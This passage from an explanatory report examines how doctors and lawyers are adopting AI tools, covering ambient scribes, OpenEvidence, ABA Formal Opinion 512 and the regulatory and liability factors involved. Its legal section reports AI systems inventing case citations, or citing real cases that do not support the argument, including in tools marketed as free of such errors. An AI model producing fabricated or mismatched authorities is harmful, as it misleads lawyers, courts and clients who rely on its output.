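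Doctors most often used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, with 39% doing so, up from 13% in 2024. Between 28% and 30% used it to summarise charts, document visits or write care plans and similar notes. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis, up from 12%. Diagnostic software is the most likely of these to need FDA clearance, while most of the rest reached doctors without premarket review. The lower use for diagnosis may have causes other than regulation, since insurers seldom pay separately for cleared AI devices and many doctors have no scans to read.

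Note-taking tools, like the one TORTUS tested in the AI Airlock, have spread especially fast. *The AI use case all health systems are adopting*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a survey of 43 health systems in which these tools were the only kind of AI that all of them had taken up. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that 62.6% of the 2,784 American hospitals using Epic's record system had adopted such a tool by June 2025. After adjustment for other differences, the share was 70% among non-profit hospitals and 29% among for-profit ones. It was also higher among hospitals with healthy finances and heavy workloads. All these hospitals are under the same FDA rules, so the rules can't explain differences this large.

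These figures overstate use, because a hospital counted as an adopter even if its parent organisation had only begun to install a tool. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes a large academic health system that offered an ambient scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on the same day in January 2025. By the end of March, clinicians were using it for 20.1% of visit notes. The benefits so far look real but modest. The American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) cites a study of five academic medical centres in which clinicians with these tools spent a little less time on records and saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

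The growth of OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers doctors' clinical questions from medical literature, fits less well with the idea that professionals wait for approval. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. These figures come from records of use by doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, not from surveys. Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, contrasts this with electronic health records, which Jena says spread only after government regulation.

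### Whether fast uptake refutes the trust argument

Doctors evidently will use AI without a regulator's approval, so any version of the trust argument that requires such approval first is wrong, at least for tools like these. But defenders of the argument can reply that doctors need little outside reassurance about these tools because they are low-risk and easy to check.

Having a doctor check the AI's draft works well for note-taking, because a doctor who was in the room can compare the draft with what the patient said. If the tool saves six minutes of typing and the check takes two, the doctor gains four minutes and still catches most errors. But participants in the AI Airlock noted that doctors may grow less careful, and some errors, such as a wrong dose, could then stay in a patient's record for years.

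Checking an AI tool's answers is less practical for clinical questions. Suppose an answer about an unfamiliar drug saves a doctor six minutes of searching, but reading the cited studies would take ten. A doctor who checks properly loses time, so many will not check. Just over half of the OpenEvidence questions concerned clinical decisions. According to a summary for French-speaking doctors, *OpenEvidence* (2026), between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own specialty, depending on the specialty, and doctors are least able to judge those answers. The study did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients did better, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

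As with the sepsis alert, the number of users can't tell us whether this uptake is useful adoption or unwarranted trust.

Doctors say they want outside checks. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% called it important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and effectiveness and monitor it over time. Only 44% called it important that other doctors they knew were using it. Many have evidently gone ahead without such validation, or have accepted their hospital's choice as a substitute. 71% worried about patients' privacy with AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools it provided. FDA clearance would not always provide the checks doctors want, and epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026) advises them to treat it as a minimum.

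### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers have taken up AI about as quickly, although no regulator examines most legal AI before sale. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by 8am, a legal software company. The share using general-purpose AI for work rose from 27% in 2024 to more than twice that by autumn 2025. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70% of law-firm lawyers use AI at least once a week, and that the share using it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports that firms adopted AI mainly because of competition. Lawyers who like AI may be more likely to answer such surveys, but that would not explain the growth.

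The main professional guidance for lawyers in the United States on using AI is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but state regulators generally base their own rules on the association's model rules. According to the D.C. Bar, it requires lawyers to have "a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the AI they use. It also covers confidentiality, communication with clients, supervision and fees. For example, a lawyer who charges by the hour may bill only for the hours worked, even if the task would have taken longer without AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes these duties as the old rule applied to a new tool.

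Evidence that the guidance changed how much lawyers use AI is hard to find. Use rose steeply after July 2024, so the opinion cannot have been a strong deterrent, and it may have reassured some lawyers that AI was permissible. But AI also improved a great deal in those months. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) notes that Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina have issued their own guidance. That would allow a comparison between states, but none of these surveys includes one. Above the Law's *Lessons From The ABA's Second Report* (2025) says that most legal professionals use AI but do not fully appreciate the challenges, which suggests that they have not yet absorbed the guidance.

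Courts have punished lawyers who relied on AI without checking it. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Penalties vary widely. In Delaware, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over one brief but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them.

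The problem has still grown. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, counted 2,203 matters on the list, 1,264 of them from 2026. A federal judge in Indiana wrote in 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

These totals do not prove that sanctions fail. If filings written with AI tripled while bad ones doubled, lawyers would have become more careful. Opponents and judges have also become better at spotting fakes. And UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that about 60% of the 1,058 American cases recorded by the start of June involved people representing themselves. They have no licence to lose and may never have heard of Opinion 512. But the other 40% is still more than 400 cases involving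 lawyers, and the list includes only the cases that somebody caught.

Newer AI models still make citation errors. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT. The share of citations that were invented or mismatched fell from around 25% in early versions to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% in GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so lawyers had more to check.

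A lawyer can usually find out in a minute that a case does not exist, but it takes much longer to read a real case and find that it does not support the argument. Demir reports this second kind of error in 933 of the listed matters. Sellers' assurances are a poor substitute for reading the cases. In a test cited by both Demir and the UNC Law Library, commercial legal research tools produced invented material for 17% to 33% of queries, though some were marketed as free of it. Those tools may have improved since, but their buyers were in the same position as hospitals choosing between scan-reading tools.

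England has come closer to premarket review. In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most English law firms, authorised Garfield, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The regulator first checked how the firm would protect confidential information, avoid conflicts of interest and control the quality of its work. Garfield's AI is not allowed to suggest case law, because it might invent citations, and it needs the client's approval for each step. Named solicitors remain responsible for its mistakes, and the firm must carry insurance.

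The regulator approved Garfield without needing a new AI law, and its conditions target known weaknesses of the technology. The regulator's review may reassure clients, but they may care more about the price, which is as little as £2 for a letter. We can't tell from a single firm how much the approval mattered.

### New rules, old liability and professional norms

People often blame new AI rules for delays in professionals' adoption of AI that have other causes. Few such rules apply to the tools that doctors and lawyers use most. For lawyers, the main exceptions come from the courts. American judges had issued more than 100 orders on AI by 2025, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). The orders range from requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI to banning filings written by AI. A ban prevents some use in that judge's court, but lawyers' use of AI still grew across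 the country.

Newer court rules mostly ask for checks that a careful lawyer would make anyway. Florida's supreme court decided in May 2026 that anyone submitting a filing must verify that the authorities it cites exist and that the citations are accurate. California's state bar and Texas have proposed similar duties. A duty to verify citations removes only the time saved by not checking them. The privacy laws that Miller and Tucker studied, which remain the clearest case of a new rule slowing professionals' adoption of a technology, removed much of what made the technology worth buying.

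Existing liability worries doctors more. The American Medical Association asked them to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it.

| Action | Average rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|
| Clear liability frameworks | 3.0 |
| Monitoring after sale | 3.4 |
| More oversight of AI medical devices, for example by the FDA | 3.6 |
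| More oversight of AI tools that are not medical devices | 4.1 |
| Rules on insurers' use of AI | 4.4 |
| Rules on patients' consent to AI | 4.7 |
| Rules on telling patients about AI | 4.8 |

When asked which regulatory actions would most increase adoption, 31% of doctors ranked clear liability first, about twice the share expected if they had ranked the actions at random. This fits the third view well, because doctors wanted clarity, which may or may not mean lighter liability. It is weaker evidence that regulation would increase adoption, because the question assumed that it would.

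The lawyers Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how jurors might treat doctors who use AI. They gave 2,000 American adults a case in which an AI system advised a doctor on a drug dose and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, people judged doctors more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended something unusual, doctors got no similar benefit from rejecting it. If real juries think the same way, doctors have less to fear from using AI than many of them suppose, though they may feel safer following its advice than questioning it.

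Unclear liability has not stopped doctors from adopting AI in general. In a survey, the share using it rose from 48% to 72% in two years, though it was still unsettled who pays for its errors. Unclear liability may still steer doctors towards using AI for notes and summaries rather than diagnosis, where a mistake is more likely to lead to a lawsuit, but the survey can't separate that effect from those of payment or FDA review. There is better evidence that liability deters manufacturers, as it did with medical implants.

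The third obstacle to adoption is the professions' own norms and procedures. In most American states, for example, licensing rules allow only lawyers to own law firms or give legal advice. A company like Garfield, founded by a lawyer and a physicist, would struggle to open in those states, even though lawyers there may use as much AI as they like. But norms can also encourage adoption. Opinion 512 suggests that lawyers may eventually have to use AI to do some tasks competently.

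A lack of staff and knowledge often slows adoption inside firms. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) finds that many firms already use AI while still working out their policies and training. In the survey the D.C. Bar cites, the share of legal professionals who called their own lack of AI knowledge a significant barrier fell from 38% to about 20% in a year. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* describes one large firm, BCLP, whose lawyers were keen to use AI but had to wait while the firm vetted tools and arranged training. NHS hospitals had similar delays with their approval committees. Careful vetting might have kept the sepsis alert out of many hospitals, but a committee that seldom meets delays good tools as much as bad ones.
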